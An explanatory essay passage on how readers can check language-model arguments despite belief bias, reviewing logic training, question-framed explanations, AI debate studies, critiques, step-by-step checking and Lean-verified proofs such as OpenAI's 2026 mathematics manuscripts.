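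The title of Boissin, Caparos and De Neys (2023), *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?*, suggests that errors on syllogisms are harder to correct than errors on bat-and-ball problems. There is good reason to expect this, since all bat-and-ball problems work in the same way and someone who understands one can solve the others, while syllogisms come in hundreds of forms. The only advice that covers all of them is to look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and finding one is difficult.

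After a logic course given by Ghasemi and colleagues, students' accuracy depended heavily on the form of the argument. The students read an explanation, with diagrams, of why two kinds of "if" argument, modus ponens and modus tollens, are valid and two others are not. They then immediately took a test in which each argument contained a nonsense word, so that belief could not interfere. They got 90% right on modus ponens and 72% on modus tollens, but only 54% and 52% on the two invalid forms, where guessing would give 50%.

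After the course, the share of arguments that students accepted when judging logic in the main task fell by about 13 percentage points, so they had become more cautious. The published coefficients also imply that the effect of belief fell by about a third in log odds, which roughly corresponds to a narrower gap between the thresholds. But every student took the course, so some of the change could be due to practice.

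Ghasemi and colleagues cite a study by Prowse Turner and Thompson in which training with verbal explanations and Venn diagrams made people more accurate on syllogisms, including those whose conclusions were possible but not necessary.

In *Can we train better medical intuition?* (2026), Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin recommend short training for doctors, who often must decide under pressure. Such training could well help with a familiar kind of mistake, such as ignoring how rare a disease is. It is less likely to help a doctor reading a long argument from a language model, because she cannot know in advance what kind of mistake it contains.

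### Explanations framed as questions

Explanations meant to help users check a model's answers can have the opposite effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which people trusted a system more simply because it gave an explanation, whether or not the trust was justified.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tried turning explanations into questions. GPT-3's defence of the Newsmax headline, for example, might become "If a channel hires a politician's former campaign manager, does it follow that the channel is planning to expand?" The user then has to consider whether the reason supports the conclusion, a step she might skip if the conclusion sounds right.

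In an experiment with about 200 people, those who saw questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than those who saw ordinary AI explanations or got no help. The questions may have helped them tell flawed statements from sound ones, or may only have made them more suspicious of every statement.

The questions are useful only if they point to the weak step. If a model makes a mistake without detecting it, nothing in particular directs its questions to that step, and they may target a sound one instead. *Questions* (2025) proposes a more systematic approach, a "reflection machine" that would choose from a taxonomy of questions based partly on Socratic questioning. The paper does not test whether this design improves people's decisions.

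### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Debate is meant to make a false case harder to sustain, because an opponent can point out its flaws. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that whether this works depends on the people who judge, and that researchers should run experiments to find out. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates about stories that only the debating models could read, and the judges did better than people who heard from a single model. However, people have few beliefs about a story they have never read, so those experiments provide little evidence about belief bias.

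In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people do have strong beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with sceptical views to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The judges first recorded their own answer. They then either followed a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy, which argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Each session took around 11 minutes.

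Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after a single adviser. Among sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

The single-adviser sessions are also close to a belief-bias experiment with machine-written arguments, because some advisers happened to support what the judge already thought. The table shows the rates, calculated from the published accuracies, at which judges ended up with the adviser's answer.

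| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser agreed with the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
| Adviser disagreed with it | 75% | 51% |

Judges accepted the adviser's answer more often when it matched their own first answer, by about 23 points on average. The effect was twice as large when the adviser was wrong (30 points) as when it was right (15 points), the same pattern as in the 1983 experiments. The judges also accepted the adviser's answer more than half the time in every cell of the table, so they seem to have relied on the machine as well as on their beliefs. Because the first answers were the judges' own, the two rows may differ in other ways, such as how much the judges knew about the claims.

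Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. Of those who started with the right answer, 13% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing from a single adviser. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 43% corrected it after a debate and 42% after hearing from an adviser. Among all judges who were highly confident in a wrong answer, only a third corrected it after a debate, compared with 42% after hearing from an adviser, though the difference was not significant. Debate therefore seems to be a weak remedy for false conclusions that readers firmly believe.

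The comparison also depends on how reliable the single adviser is. If judges accepted its answers at the same rates but it was right 70% of the time, they would be about as accurate as after a debate. If it was right 90% of the time, they would get about 79% right, which is better than debate but worse than copying the adviser. Debate makes most sense when nobody knows how far to trust the model, since one side always argues for the right answer.

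Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. Models given a particular person's profile and beliefs got 78.5% right, compared with 69.8% for models without a profile. Using models removes the human judge's bias, but models can be biased too.

### Critiques and smaller steps

A simpler method is to have a model critique an argument. Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model's critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

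A critique can make an argument much easier to check. To reject the invalid cigarette argument, a reader normally has to find a counterexample herself. If a critique supplies one, such as a world where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, she only has to confirm that it fits the premises and makes the conclusion false.

But critics also make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 arguments are wrong, and that a critic finds the flaw in 8 of them but also claims to find one in 30% of the sound arguments. Of its 35 critiques, 27 are mistaken. The reader has to judge each one and may be too quick to dismiss a critique of a conclusion she believes. Critiques that give a specific counterexample are safer than general complaints, because a valid argument has no real counterexamples.

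Splitting an argument into steps and judging each one separately also makes checking easier, because it replaces one hard judgement with many easy ones. The students Trippas tested were much more accurate on simple syllogisms than on complex ones. Readers may also have no opinion about an intermediate conclusion, so their beliefs have less influence on how they judge that step.

But the individual judgements have to be very accurate. If a reader wrongly objects to only 2% of sound steps and her mistakes are independent, she will object to at least one step in a sound 20-step argument about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). With 50 steps, this rises to 64%. She can recheck the steps she objected to, but she will then be judging each one knowing that the whole argument depends on it.

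Checking the steps also can't reveal a mistake in how someone divided the argument. The premises of the cigarette argument fit at least three situations, but a model might present only two:

- No cigarettes are addictive, but whisky is. Some addictive things are therefore not cigarettes.
- Expensive cigarettes are addictive, and so is whisky. Some addictive things are therefore not cigarettes.

Both steps are correct, but the argument fails because it leaves out the third situation, in which the conclusion is false. A reader who checks each step carefully will still accept the argument unless she also asks whether it covers every situation. Answering that question takes the same search for a counterexample that made the original problem hard.

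### Proofs that a computer checks

A reader can do some checks without judging the argument, such as running a program, redoing a calculation or looking up a quotation. The result will be the same whether or not she finds the answer plausible. But a check can miss errors it doesn't test for. In the study by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs could pass every simple test that the judges wrote.

The strictest checks of this kind are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof, and a computer can then confirm that every step follows. Someone could write a Lean proof from the premises of the cigarette argument that some cigarettes are not addictive, but not that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because that conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from those premises.

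OpenAI has published two large sets of mathematical results that differ in how much of the work a computer has checked. The first, announced in August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had a Lean proof for each of its ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that the files did not contain "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

The second set, from October 2026, is much larger and only partly checked. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew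 three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version by then, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI plans to add more.

For the rest, people have to rely on readers. OpenAI itself wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level problems, that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Even a low rate of convincing mistakes matters when a model attempts thousands of problems. If it solved 300 of 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for just 2% of the others, 74 of its 374 apparent solutions would be wrong, or about one in five. (These figures are invented, and nobody yet knows the real error rate.)

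A successful formal check still leaves some questions open, most importantly whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that looks like the intended one but has a different meaning for small numbers.

The word "all" can cause similar trouble. In Lean, an "all" statement does not imply that the things it describes exist, so for the earlier argument about canines, the author would have to add a premise that they do. An author who adds too much can make the premises contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem will not apply to anything.

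A file with no "sorry" in it can also assume a difficult claim as an axiom instead of proving it. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so anyone who looks can easily find such an assumption. The written manuscript can contain mistakes that are not in the formal proof, because the computer checks only the formal version. Techno-Science also points out that a formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important.

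The proof checker Lean can't verify most of the arguments people ask language models for, because they depend on facts about the world. Lean could confirm that a diagnosis follows from a list of symptoms and medical rules, but not that the patient has the symptoms or that the rules are true. Even in mathematics, someone has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. This usually takes much less reading than the full proof, but a reader who expects the statement to match the problem can easily miss a difference.
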